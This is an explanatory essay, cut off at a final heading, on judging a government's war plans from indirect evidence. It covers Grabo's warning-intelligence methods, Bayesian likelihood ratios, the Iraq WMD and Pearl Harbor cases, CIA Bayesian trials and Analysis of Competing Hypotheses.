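# Judging an actor's plans from troop movements, construction and other indirect evidence

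## What counts as indirect evidence of a plan

Governments often have to judge what another government is about to do without access to its orders or to the people who gave them. Their analysts work instead from visible signs, such as troops changing station or freight trains running late because the army needs the track. Intelligence services call this warning intelligence, or indications intelligence, and the United States made it a specialism early in the Cold War. Cynthia Grabo (2002) describes its methods in *Anticipating Surprise*. She was a US government analyst from 1942 to 1980 and specialised in warning from 1949. She wrote the book in the early 1970s as a classified textbook, and the 2002 edition is a shortened public version.

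She illustrates her principles with China's intervention in the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, American and allied forces under General Douglas MacArthur were pursuing a collapsing North Korean army towards the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border. On 3 October, Chinese officials summoned the Indian ambassador in Beijing and told him that China would send troops if those forces crossed the 38th parallel, the old line between the two Koreas. The forces crossed it, and around 26 October they met Chinese units inside Korea. On 26 November, the Chinese launched a massive offensive against troops who had not prepared to defend against it.

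Whether the Americans "had warning" depends on whether the question is about what analysts saw, what they concluded from it, or what commanders did about it.

Analysts had many reports of a troop build-up in Manchuria, the Chinese region north of the Yalu, and of war preparations elsewhere in China. Troop trains had disrupted ordinary freight there since the summer. In early November Chinese propaganda shifted to all-out support for North Korea. By then American units held Chinese prisoners and had identified their formations.

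The conclusions came later and were less steady. When President Truman and MacArthur met on Wake Island on 15 October, both brought assessments that Chinese intervention was unlikely. In the week before the first contact, the interagency committee responsible for warning recorded an increasing probability that China had decided against overt intervention. It reasoned that China should already have come in if it meant to fight, because North Korea was losing ground every day that China would have to win back. By 15 November the interagency judgement had reversed, and Grabo considers that it gave substantial warning of a major intervention, though the warning could have been clearer and more forceful.

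Commanders did not halt the advance on the Yalu in response to the warning, or prepare a defence against a possible Chinese attack. Grabo blames this inaction for the failure, and adds that a single staff officer who had convinced MacArthur at the right moment could have changed the course of events. This verdict favours her own colleagues, since she served on the warning committee's staff. But the warning also came late and understated the Chinese force. Grabo herself records that the committee misjudged the situation in October, and that the Chinese force in Manchuria was probably at least twice as large as most estimates at the time. She also says that nobody can now establish who read the November judgement or believed it.

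### Direct and indirect evidence

Direct evidence of a plan is evidence of the decision itself: an order, a plan in force, an intercepted instruction, or a source who knows what the leaders have decided. Analysts rarely get it, but there are exceptions. In the winter of 1939–40, Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy head of German counter-intelligence, told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin nearly every date that Hitler set for attacking the Netherlands. In Vietnam and Laos, captured documents sometimes accurately described the operations that communist forces had planned for a whole season.

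Indirect evidence shows something that tends to accompany a plan, and the analyst has to infer the plan from it. Examples are the disrupted freight traffic in China in 1950 and a government's sudden bulk purchase of anti-malarial drugs, which Grabo mentions as a possible sign that an army is about to move into a particular region.

Whether evidence of a plan is direct or indirect depends on what the evidence is about, not how good it is. The Chinese prisoners proved that Chinese soldiers were in Korea, but they were only indirect evidence of an offensive three weeks later, because China could have sent those soldiers to hold a strip of land south of the Yalu. The message to the Indian ambassador is harder to classify. It came from officials who may have known the decision, but a government that has decided nothing can make the same threat in the hope of not having to fight, and most people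 who heard of the message thought it was a bluff. Even an explicit threat is therefore best treated as indirect evidence.

Direct evidence does not end the uncertainty either. Hitler is said to have postponed the attack in the west 29 times, often at the last minute. Oster's reports were right about the plans, but repeatedly no attack followed. When he gave a week's notice of the real date, 10 May 1940, the Dutch did not even alert their forces. According to Grabo, the only wholly reliable sign of an intention to attack is immediate access to the enemy's decision or to the order carrying it out, and leaders can still change their minds after that.

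### Indicators, indications and two kinds of warning

Analysts who work mostly from indirect evidence need to separate what they expect from what they have found. Grabo defines an *indicator* as a step that an adversary should or may take in preparing for hostilities, which analysts list in advance as something to watch for. An *indication* is information that such a step is actually under way, or any other fact that seems to be evidence of what the adversary will do. For example, calling up reservists is an indicator, and a report from a provincial town that its reservists left on Tuesday is an indication.

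An indication can be almost anything, including a rumour, a photograph, a diplomatic note or the absence of something that is normally there. It may point towards war, away from it, or in no clear direction. Analysts write "this may indicate" when they have confirmed an event but are unsure what it means, and "if true, this indicates" when they are unsure whether the event happened.

Grabo's short monograph *Warning Intelligence* (1987) distinguishes tactical from strategic warning. Tactical warning is notice that an attack is under way, or so close that the forces are moving or nobody can call them back. Strategic warning is any judgement that an attack is probable, made early enough for decision-makers to take countermeasures. It need not include a date. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart. Grabo asks, without answering, which kind a warning of the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia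 would have been if someone had issued it in the early afternoon of 20 August 1968, hours before the troops crossed the border.

In 1945 Japan had indirect evidence of the Soviet plan to attack its army in Manchuria, but no direct evidence. Japanese intelligence officers had followed the Soviet build-up in the Far East since December 1944. They had estimated that the Trans-Siberian Railway would have to be devoted to military traffic for at least 100 days before the Soviet Union could attack. By late July the trains were carrying almost nothing but supplies and rear-service troops, so the officers correctly inferred that the combat units were already in place. They concluded that the attack could come at any time after 1 August. It came around midnight on 8 August, and the army in Manchuria had no immediate warning.

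Grabo explains a common pattern in which new evidence thins out just before an attack. Large movements of troops and supplies, the preparations outsiders can see best, often begin weeks or months ahead. The preparations left for the last days (staff conferences, the issue of ammunition, the final order) involve little visible activity. An analyst who reads only the latest reports may therefore conclude that the danger is passing.

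### How analysts make an indicator list

American intelligence agencies began writing indicator lists in about 1948, with the Soviet Union in mind. Analysts work backwards from an attack to what it requires. An army that is going to fight must at a minimum have combat supplies, move or at least go on alert, and receive an order. Each requirement breaks down into observable steps, so a heading such as "mobilisation of manpower" becomes a dozen or more entries. Grabo says analysts can find these steps through logic and long historical precedent, the adversary's military doctrine, and its conduct in a recent war or crisis. She values the adversary's actual conduct most, and prefers crises that ended in fighting, because after a crisis that ended without it nobody can be sure which of the observed steps were preparations for war.

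The analyst then has to ask how often each step happens when no war follows. The short list below is an example compiled from steps that Grabo discusses, not from any agency's own list.

| What an attack requires | Indicator to watch for | Would ordinary activity explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilisation | The army keeps reservists beyond the legal peacetime limit | A drill explains the call-up, but not the overstay |
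| Transport | The army requisitions civilian lorries and railway wagons | Partly; a large requisition at harvest time is hard to explain |
| Fuel | Civilians run short while the army's own movements increase | Often, since shortages have many causes |
| Ammunition | Front-line units receive their basic combat load | Partly; a temporary alert may also lead to it |
| Medical units | Doctors receive sudden call-up papers and blood collection rises steeply | Hardly, unless there is an epidemic or a disaster |
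| Survival of supply routes | Crews stockpile rails and bridging equipment along the main lines | Hardly, if the state expects a long peace |
| Command and communications | The armed forces set up wartime commands and message traffic surges | A big exercise explains the traffic, but not the commands |
| Political preparation | Propaganda changes abruptly and leaders cancel trips | Often; governments also do this to apply pressure |

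Grabo objects to the saying that all indicators are ambiguous, because some steps, such as full national mobilisation, almost never occur except in preparation for war. How much one such step should change a judgement is a question of probability, which needs separate treatment.

Even a major war may involve only a small fraction of the steps on a full list of war preparations, and the best intelligence collection will observe fewer still. Early lists sorted the steps into long-range, intermediate and short-range, but agencies mostly stopped doing this because the steps don't reliably happen in that order. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May, and one regiment reportedly received its ammunition on 9 May, then had it withdrawn. Grabo says bluntly that ticking off items on a list has never produced a warning. She thinks a list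 may help the analysts who write it more than anyone who receives it, because writing it forces them to learn how the other side goes to war.

Grabo puts more trust in a chronology, in which the analyst enters every odd event under the day it happened rather than the day it was reported. A secret call-up of reservists and a change in the newspapers may look unrelated when the reports arrive six weeks apart, but the chronology may show that both began in the same week, which suggests a common decision behind them. Critics say the method makes connections out of coincidence, and Grabo concedes that this is a fair objection when an analyst includes everything. She replies that after a crisis, more of the odd facts nearly always prove relevant than most people thought at the time. This gives the method some support, though only from cases where a crisis did occur.

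Analysts also disagree about how much proof to demand. Those who keep the order of battle, the register of an enemy's units and their positions, traditionally accept a unit only once they have located and identified it. Warning analysts treat the units accepted this way as the minimum present. When North Vietnam sent its first two regiments into South Vietnam in the winter of 1964 to 1965, order-of-battle analysts took ten months to accept them. Hanoi's broadcasts about the thousands of men needed at the front provided evidence of its mobilisation months, and in some cases years, before analysts had confirmed the individual units. The strict standard protects the register from error but is poorly suited to judgements that must be made early.

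### The warning offices

Grabo (1972), in *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence*, the classified original of her textbook, traces American indications work to the Berlin blockade of 1948. By early 1949 at least two small groups were collecting indications, one in Army intelligence and an interagency one under the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Policymakers probably never saw their reports. By the spring of 1950 both groups were gravely worried that the communist states were preparing for aggression in one or more areas. But they had not singled out Korea before the North attacked in June, so the claim in her books that indications analysts correctly predicted the attack needs qualifying.

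In response to the attack, the US government formed the Joint Intelligence Indications Committee within weeks. The committee issued numbered weekly reports from August 1950 and became the Watch Committee in January 1951. Army staff did its research until 1954, when the government created the National Indications Center, an interagency office with analysts who worked on warning full time. The United States, Britain and Canada came to share agreed lists of indicators. In 1975 the government abolished the committee and cut its research staff. Grabo recounts that direction of the work eventually passed to a National Intelligence Officer for Warning, who answered to the Director of Central Intelligence. Private analysts can now do such work too, using commercial satellite images, and publish what they find.

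### Why confirmation comes too late

This work produces a less certain result than its users want. Grabo writes that a warning is a hypothesis that can be "neither confirmed nor refuted until it is too late". Only the attack itself can confirm that an attack was coming, and by then the warning is no longer useful.

Refuting a warning is harder, because the warning may still be right even if nothing happens on the expected day. Grabo cites a count of 162 military operations with a set date, in which about 44 per cent started late and only about half kept to schedule. An attack may also never come because the threatened country gives way or the two sides settle. The United States did not bomb the Soviet missile bases in Cuba in 1962, but Grabo holds that an attack was likely and that the Soviet Union removed the missiles for that reason. A warning that prevents an attack can therefore look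 like a false alarm afterwards.

Her claim is about proof, but evidence can change the odds long before there is proof. In the last week of August 1939, nobody could have proved that war was imminent in Europe, but nearly everyone rightly thought it almost certain. Similarly, reservists going home makes an attack less likely but does not rule it out. Grabo therefore describes warning as an assessment of probabilities. She complains that officials in a crisis press for a degree of proof that no analyst can supply, because the event still depends on people who can change their minds.

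## How much a single indicator should change a judgement

If warning is an assessment of probabilities, analysts need a way to decide how much each new fact should change it. The standard method is Bayes's rule, named after Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman whose essay on it reached the Royal Society in 1763, after his death. CIA analysts began testing the rule on war warnings in 1967.

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which set the probability that something is true against the probability that it is false. A 10 per cent chance of attack is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1972), gives the rule in this form:

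revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the plan exists before the analyst counts the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the evidence would appear if the plan exists, divided by the probability that it would appear if the plan does not exist. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Analysts who ask whether ordinary activity would explain a step on an indicator list are asking about the second of these probabilities.

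### A worked example

Suppose a country is threatening its neighbour, and an analyst starts with a 10 per cent probability that it plans to attack. The numbers here are illustrative. Satellite pictures then show troops massed at the border. The analyst judges that the probability of troops massing is 95 per cent if the country plans to attack and 50 per cent if it is bluffing or holding an exercise. The likelihood ratio is therefore 95 ÷ 50, or 1.9. This raises the odds of a planned attack from 1:9 to 1.9:9, a probability of about 17 per cent.

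Reports then arrive that the army has moved blood supplies and field hospitals forward. The analyst puts the probability of this at 0.7 if an attack is coming and 0.07 if it is not, a ratio of 10. The odds of an attack become 19 to 9, a probability of about 68 per cent.

Counting cases shows why the two pieces of evidence differ so much. Out of 10,000 such crises, 1,000 would involve a planned attack and 9,000 would not. Troops would mass in 950 of the attacks, but also in 4,500 of the bluffs and exercises, so most crises with massed troops would end without an attack. The army would also send field hospitals forward in 665 of those 950 attacks, but in only 315 of the 4,500 other cases. Of the 980 crises with both signs, 665 would be attacks.

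| Evidence counted so far | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% | 1% |
| Massed troops | 1.9 | 17% | 2% |
| Forward blood supplies and field hospitals as well | 10 | 68% | 16% |

Massed troops accompany attacks more often than field hospitals do (0.95 against 0.7), but they are much weaker evidence of an attack because armies mass troops for many other reasons. The analyst's estimate of how often a sign appears without an attack therefore needs the most care. For field hospitals, raising the 0.7 to 1 would lift the final figure only from 68 to 75 per cent, while doubling the probability that they appear without an attack, from 0.07 to 0.14, would lower it to 51 per cent.

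The conclusion depends as much on the starting probability as on the evidence. If two analysts agree on every other number in the example, the one who starts from 10 per cent ends at 68 per cent, and the one who starts from 1 per cent ends at 16 per cent. Their starting probabilities may differ because they hold different beliefs about what the country would ever do. They could still agree on the response, since a 16 per cent chance of invasion may be enough to justify precautions.

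### Evidence that fits every explanation

A new report that fits with an attack may fit just as well with the alternatives. Nicholas Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* (1976), gives an example from the CIA's work on the Middle East. An Israeli finance minister said on the radio that the country's economic situation was one of war and scarcity. A hypothetical analyst thinks it 99 per cent likely that the minister would say this if Israel were about to attack Syria, and 80 per cent likely if it were not. The remark should therefore raise the analyst's estimate of the chance of an attack only slightly, for example from 10 per cent to 12 per cent.

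The ratio also depends on what the analyst means by "no invasion". Zlotnick imagines a big power that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. If "no invasion" includes a quiet summer, the troop movement is strong evidence of invasion. But after weeks of grim warnings and military alerts, a quiet summer is no longer plausible. The only plausible alternative to invasion is heavy pressure that stops just short of it, and a government doing that would move troops too. The ratio is then close to 1, and the troop movement hardly changes the odds. Evidence can therefore lose much of its value near the climax of a crisis, when people most want to know whether an invasion is coming.

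The Soviet Union created this problem deliberately in 1969. After border fighting with China that year, it combined offers of talks with increasingly provocative threats, according to the American research organisation CNA, and hinted that it might strike China's nuclear facilities. A government preparing such a strike might drop hints to test reactions, but one that only wanted to frighten China into negotiating would certainly do so.

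### Ten reports of one exercise

An analyst can multiply likelihood ratios together only if each item adds information that the others do not contain. If ten reports describe the same massed troops and the analyst gives each a ratio of 1.9, the combined ratio is 1.9 to the tenth power, or about 613. A 10 per cent estimate then rises to nearly 99 per cent, although the analyst has learned only one fact, which should raise the estimate to 17 per cent.

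Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* (1967) recommends counting events rather than reports. Successive photographs of one missile site under construction count as one item of evidence, as do many broadcasts on the same propaganda theme. Several reports of an event may make the analyst surer that it happened, but they do not make the event a stronger sign of the actor's plan.

Dependence is harder to spot between different events. The worked example assumed that, among bluffs and exercises, field hospitals are no more common where troops have massed than where they have not. That may be wrong, because one large exercise can involve both. In the extreme case, field hospitals never move forward unless troops have massed. Seeing the hospitals would then imply that troops had massed, so the two signs together would have a ratio of 10 instead of 19, and the final probability would be 53 per cent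 instead of 68.

Evidence is double counted when the two signs remain linked even if we assume one of the explanations is true, for example because the same exercise produces both. The fact that both signs tend to appear before attacks and be absent otherwise does no harm, since that is what makes them indicators.

### The tanker trucks in Iraq

Both errors contributed to a misjudgement of Iraq's weapons programmes. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had restarted producing chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found neither. The WMD Commission (2005), which President George W. Bush appointed to investigate, told him that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons. Its chapter *Case Study: Iraq* reconstructs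 the agencies' reasoning.

Through 2001 the agencies still reported no evidence of large-scale chemical production. They changed their minds mainly because of satellite photography. From March 2002, analysts saw trucks moving material in and out of ammunition depots, and at about 11 sites they noticed details they associated with chemical weapons. The most important was a distinctive tanker, the "Samarra-type" truck, which had regularly accompanied Iraqi chemical shipments in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War of 1991.

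Analysts had reason from this history to expect such trucks if Iraq was moving chemical munitions, but they could not tell from it how often the trucks would turn up at a depot that held only ordinary ammunition. The commission points out that the tankers could have been there to supply water or fight fires. After the war, the government's own imagery analysts re-examined one of the most suspicious sites, the Al Musayyib Barracks, using inspections and interviews with its former commanders. They concluded that the activity had been conventional maintenance and logistics.

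Analysts took the trucks as a sign of chemical munitions. They then reasoned that so many shipments meant the army already had these weapons in its supply system, and that Iraq must therefore have made more of them within the past year. The commission faults them for not carrying the uncertainty of each step into the next. If each of these three inferences had, for example, an 80 per cent chance of being right given the one before, the chance that all three were right would be about 51 per cent. The estimate nevertheless stated without qualification that production had resumed, and it put the stockpile at between 100 and 500 metric tons, much of it added in the last year.

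Even the increase in truck traffic was doubtful. American satellites had begun photographing suspect sites more intensively in March 2002, the same month analysts began to see the new activity. Some sites, including Al Musayyib, had no earlier regular photographs for comparison. The pictures were therefore likely to show more trucks whether or not Iraq was using more. The commission found that the analysts did not know about the change in coverage.

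The other reports that seemed to confirm the finding were weak and partly connected. None of the human sources on chemical production counted as highly reliable. Some analysts were more confident because of a separate judgement that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, but nearly all the information on those came from one man, codenamed Curveball, who had invented it. The commission also noticed that frequent items on one topic in the president's daily intelligence briefing made the evidence seem to be mounting, even when every item came from the same source.

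Analysts had good reason to start with a high prior. Iraq had used chemical weapons, hidden its programmes before and obstructed inspectors, and the commission calls the belief that it retained a chemical capability the only sensible conclusion on the evidence. Analysts erred when they went from that belief to concluding that Iraq had resumed production and held large stocks, using evidence with a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

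### The aluminium tubes

The judgement about Iraq's nuclear programme rested mainly on its attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which American intelligence learned of in March 2001. The CIA concluded that the tubes were most likely for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

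All the agencies agreed that the tubes *could* serve in centrifuges, and the CIA stressed this agreement when it briefed policymakers. But the fact that a use is possible is only weak evidence that it is probable. Analysts needed to estimate how likely Iraq would be to order exactly these tubes for each purpose.

The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996, but they were a poor choice for centrifuges. A prototype centrifuge that Iraq had built before the Gulf War had four to five times the enrichment capacity of one made with these tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker centrifuges to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year, and it was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000. The Department of Energy noted that no country seeking the bomb had ever run so many.

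A state with that rocket programme would probably have wanted the tubes whether or not it was also reviving its nuclear programme. The purchase therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of a nuclear revival, although most of the agencies called it "compelling".

They got the bottom half of the ratio wrong partly because they had not looked it up. The army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, judged it highly unlikely that the tubes were for rockets, which made the CIA more confident. But the centre's two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket from which Iraq had copied its own. The CIA declined because it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

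The agencies also treated Iraq's explanation as evidence against it. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a likely cover story. The commission concluded that the analysts had "erected a theory that almost could not be disproved". Under Bayes's rule, the possible answers cannot all count in the same direction, because the probability before the evidence arrives must equal the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If Iraq's claim about rockets made it more likely that the tubes were for centrifuges, the absence of that claim would have to make it less likely.

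The Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau reached the better answer about the tubes before the war, so this criticism does not rest on hindsight alone. The Department of Energy still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, because of other purchases and the regrouping of nuclear scientists. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, judged rockets to be the best explanation for the tubes, but it also found evidence that did not fit. Shortly before the war, Iraq had accepted lower-quality tubes for the same rockets.

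### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

Likelihood ratios are hard to judge after the event. The classic account of this difficulty is *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), by the American historian Roberta Wohlstetter, about the Japanese attack on the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. Wohlstetter divides the evidence the United States had before the attack into signals, which point to a particular danger, and noise, the mass of irrelevant or contradictory signs that point to other dangers or to none. She argues that American officials had plenty of signals but failed because they could not tell them from the noise.

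One of her signals is a message of 24 September 1941, in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where warships lay within Pearl Harbor, area by area. American code-breakers, who were reading Japan's diplomatic cipher, intercepted it. An officer reading the traffic at the time could take the message for ordinary naval curiosity, because Tokyo was also asking its representatives in other ports about ships. After the attack, it looked like preparation for a bombing raid.

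In the first days of December 1941, Japan ordered several of its embassies and consulates to destroy their codes. The order was strong evidence of war but much weaker evidence about where the war would begin, since Japan would have sent the same order before an attack confined to South-East Asia. The Americans knew that Japanese forces were moving in that direction, and Japan did attack there at almost the same time as it attacked Pearl Harbor. The order could therefore have a high likelihood ratio for whether war was coming and a ratio near 1 for where it would begin.

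Once people know the outcome, they pick out the signs that pointed to it and forget the ones that pointed elsewhere, so the warning seems obvious. In terms of Bayes's rule, they overstate the likelihood ratio because they see that the sign came before the attack but do not count how often similar signs appeared when no attack followed. Zlotnick writes that experienced analysts are familiar with evidence that was ambiguous when it arrived and became telling only in later inquiries.

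The historian David Kahn disputed in 1991 that the signals were there, arguing that Japan had sent no message that anyone could have read as a statement that it would attack Pearl Harbor, and that the real problem was a lack of information. His case is stronger on where Japan would attack, because the known signals did little to distinguish Hawaii from the other targets, but there was already good evidence that war was near.

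### The CIA's Bayesian trials

The CIA took up Bayes's rule because of laboratory findings that people draw weaker conclusions than their evidence supports. Psychologists at the University of Michigan gave volunteers invented intelligence reports and asked how much more likely each would be before various wars than in peace. They then used the rule to combine each volunteer's answers and compared the result with the volunteer's conclusion. Zlotnick reports that when the answers implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, the volunteers typically settled on 2 to 1, and when the answers implied 19 to 1 in favour of peace, they settled on about 6 to 1. Blunt, Luckie and colleagues (1967) also applied the rule to military intelligence in *The Role of Plausible Reasoning Within Military Intelligence*, under a contract with the US Navy.

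The CIA's first reported test replayed the months before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Zlotnick and his colleagues compared the hypothesis that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba with the hypothesis that it would send only other military aid. Their replay started in January 1962, with odds of 10 to 1 against missiles. The Soviet Union had never placed such missiles in another country, and aerial photographs had confirmed none of the more than 200 missile reports from agents and refugees.

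The analysts then gave each event a likelihood ratio and a reliability rating between 0 and 1. They raised the ratio to the power of the rating, so that doubtful reports moved the odds less. One report said that a Cuban, possibly Che Guevara, had compared NATO's bases to a belt around the Soviet Union and said that in September Cuba would be its buckle. The analysts judged this report 1.5 times as likely if missiles were coming as if they were not, and rated its reliability at 0.5, which reduced the ratio to about 1.2.

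By mid-September the odds against missiles had fallen to 3 to 1. This supported that month's official estimate, which also judged missiles unlikely. The odds were even by the end of the first week of October, about a week before American aircraft photographed the missile sites.

The result is encouraging but weak. The analysts did the exercise in 1967, when they already knew the outcome, which may have influenced the ratios. Merging overlapping reports also left them with few separate items, so the starting odds of 10 to 1 still strongly affected the result. Zlotnick suggests that in such cases an analyst might do best to report only how far the evidence has shifted the odds. Here it shifted them tenfold, and almost half of that movement, in proportional terms, came in the last three weeks.

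The next trial used a crisis that was still under way. In August 1969, several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union might launch a major attack on China within a month. Charles Fisk, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* (1972), describes how six senior analysts from six CIA offices followed the question through September. On 30 August they gave starting probabilities for such an attack of 20, 20, 25, 35, 40 and 85 per cent.

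Each week the analysts estimated the probability of war directly, as they normally would. They also listed the events of the past week that had influenced them, and the organisers merged these into one list with as little overlap as possible. Each analyst then judged how likely it was that each event had really happened, and how probable the event would be if war was coming and if it was not. The organisers put these answers through a version of Bayes's rule and used each week's result as the next week's prior.

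No attack came. For five of the six analysts, the calculated probability had always been lower than the intuitive one, and so closer to the outcome. For the sixth, who had started at 85 per cent, the calculated probability had always been higher.

This is weak evidence of accuracy. The only outcome was peace, so halving every intuitive estimate would have been more accurate than intuition for all six analysts. The trial could not show whether the calculated probability would have risen in time before a real attack. Fisk also describes the hypothesis as a strike on China's nuclear facilities, a nuclear attack and a war, which do not have the same probability.

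Fisk thought the method was more valuable as a record of how analysts weighed the evidence. Before the trial, analysts accused each other of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check who had considered what. With the ratios written down, they could see where they disagreed. For example, when the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, visited Beijing in September, one analyst rated the visit as irrelevant to the risk of war, while another considered it a very strong sign that there would be no war.

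The CIA's Office of Political Research later used the rule in regular reports on three possible conflicts: a North Vietnamese offensive in 1974, a war between the Soviet Union and China, and a war between Israel and its neighbours. For the Middle East reports, analysts submitted relevant items each period, a coordinator circulated the combined list, and each analyst rated the items alone. If two items seemed to overlap, analysts were to rate only one. Schweitzer says that the calculations moved towards "no hostilities" sooner than the analysts' intuition did, and that none of the three conflicts broke out during the reporting periods. He adds that nobody could know how well the method predicts war until a war broke out.

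Schweitzer and Zlotnick both found problems that better arithmetic does not solve. Evidence about a government's intentions goes out of date when the government makes new decisions, so Schweitzer's office regularly dropped old items and recalculated. Some analysts adjusted their ratings to get the answer they wanted. Zlotnick notes that reliability ratings can become circular, since an analyst who thinks the idea of missiles in Cuba is absurd will also distrust a refugee who claims to have seen one. Trials on current events are also inherently weak tests, because the status quo usually continues and surprises, which matter most, are rare.

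### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Most agencies adopted methods with less arithmetic. The best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote for internal use at the CIA between 1978 and 1986. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then works along each row, marking whether that item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst drops items that fit every explanation and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. The analyst then checks how far this result depends on a few items that might be wrong, and lists future events that would change it.

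Working along the rows is a verbal version of the likelihood ratio, and it addresses the error the agencies made with the tubes. An analyst who had filled in a column for rockets would have needed to find out what Iraqi rockets were made of. The method gives less protection against double counting, since ten dependent reports can fill ten rows. It also has no set step for including the prior, and a simple count of inconsistencies gives a slight misfit the same weight as a near-impossibility. Heuer recognized some of these weaknesses and told analysts not to accept the table's result automatically.

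Experiments have given the method limited support. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), Paul Lehner and colleagues tested whether the method stops people from favouring evidence for what they already believe. It reduced this bias, but only among participants without professional experience of analysis.

David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested accuracy more directly in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018). They compared analysts who had just learned the method with others from the same intake who had not, using a problem with a correct numerical answer. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Simple statistics helped far more. The mean error fell by 61 per cent when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent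 and then averaged them across analysts.

A companion study by Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel (2019) found that the trained analysts did not follow all the steps, so the failure may be partly due to how people use the method. Real warning problems are also messier than the test, and long practice might help more than one course. Still, there is no good experimental evidence that the method makes judgements more accurate. The better reason to use it is that it leaves a record others can check, and Fisk made the same argument for the Bayesian trials.

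The CIA has continued to publish new techniques. In *Combating Surprise* (2022), Chris Batchelder proposes a "kinetic predictive" technique for questions such as whether Russia will invade Ukraine. It concentrates on behaviour and action, and the analyst has to set out a path of steps or conditions that would lead to the event. This resembles the older practice of working backwards from an attack to its requirements.

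Batchelder bases the technique on declassified records of intelligence successes, inquiries into failures and his own experience in intelligence. These are reasonable sources for a proposal, but they are not a controlled test, because he already knew the outcomes when he drew his lessons. In a controlled test, analysts would record forecasts with and without the technique before anyone knew the outcome. The test would also need to include crises in which a government went partway down the path and then stopped.

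## Capability, preparation and decision

A government can go a long way towards war and then stop, which makes its intentions risky to predict. Under an old military rule, intelligence officers should estimate only what an enemy is able to do, not what it intends to do. The rationale is that outsiders can observe capabilities by photographing and counting tanks, aircraft and supply dumps, but they cannot observe intentions, which a few leaders carry in their heads and may change overnight. On this reasoning, any estimate of intentions would be guesswork.

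The rule comes from the needs of commanders in the field, where it is most convincing. A commander facing an enemy division has to defend against whatever that division could do. Preparing for an attack that never comes wastes some labour, but wrongly guessing that the enemy will stay put may lose the whole force. Grabo accepts this reasoning and thinks that armies have lost battles, and probably wars, by ignoring it. If the commanders in Korea had followed the rule in November 1950, they would have prepared a defence whatever they believed about Chinese intentions.

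A commander faces one enemy in one place and can prepare for most of what that enemy could do, but a government faces many states that could harm it and cannot mobilise against all of them all the time. It has to choose which capabilities to worry about now, which requires judging intentions. Grabo points out that after a surprise, officials and legislators complain that nobody told them it was going to happen, and are not satisfied to hear that analysts had reported the capability. Their demand for such a warning does not prove that analysts can give one, however, so she also disputes both premises.

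### Are capabilities easier to judge than intentions?

Grabo writes that intelligence services can usually work out which units a foreign army has if they get years to do it. During a build-up they have weeks, and the army is moving and trying to hide. She says they underestimated the forces involved in nearly all the recent cases where proof later became available, including before North Korea's attack in June 1950 and during North Vietnam's mobilisation in 1965 and 1966. When she wrote, nobody had established how many troops the Soviet Union sent into Hungary in 1956.

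Supplies are harder to judge than units. Analysts often assume that ammunition and fuel have moved forward with the troops, although an army without them may have no capability. Photographs also don't show morale or the quality of an army's leaders.

Analysts sometimes overestimate forces too. In the 1950s the United States credited the Soviet Union with considerably more missiles than it had. Grabo's examples of underestimated build-ups all come from cases in which the army went into action, so they cannot show how often analysts overestimate build-ups that lead to no action. The examples still show that counting forces is much less reliable than the rule implies.

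Intentions are sometimes obvious. During the Vietnam War, there was little doubt that North Vietnam meant to supply its units in the South through Laos, but analysts struggled to estimate how much was getting through. Grabo also imagines the German high command looking across the Channel in the spring of 1944 at the enormous Allied build-up in Britain. It would have been absurd for the generals to say they could see the Allies' capability but not judge their intention. She admits this is an extreme case.

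She also observes that analysts judge intentions every day without noticing it. An agency that sees no sign of China preparing to attack the offshore islands in the Taiwan Strait may go for years without writing that an attack is unlikely. Its silence is a judgement of intention, and usually a correct one. Analysts tend to invoke the rule against judging intentions only when the situation changes and they would have to predict an attack, so they apply it to forecasts of war but not to forecasts of peace.

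Grabo thinks nothing, including intentions, is more important to warning than an accurate description of capabilities. She also thinks an extraordinary build-up is often the best single indication of intent, because states do not usually pay for one without expecting to use it. An attack becomes more probable as the build-up grows relative to the opponent's forces and departs further from normal activity.

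According to Grabo, analysts accept this readily in wartime but resist it in peacetime, when they may offer implausible explanations for a massive build-up. She calls this resistance a psychological hurdle. Some of it is reasonable, because an army already at war has few reasons to mass troops except to attack, while an army at peace also masses them for exercises and threats. In peacetime, the same build-up is therefore weaker evidence of a planned attack.

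### From capability to decision

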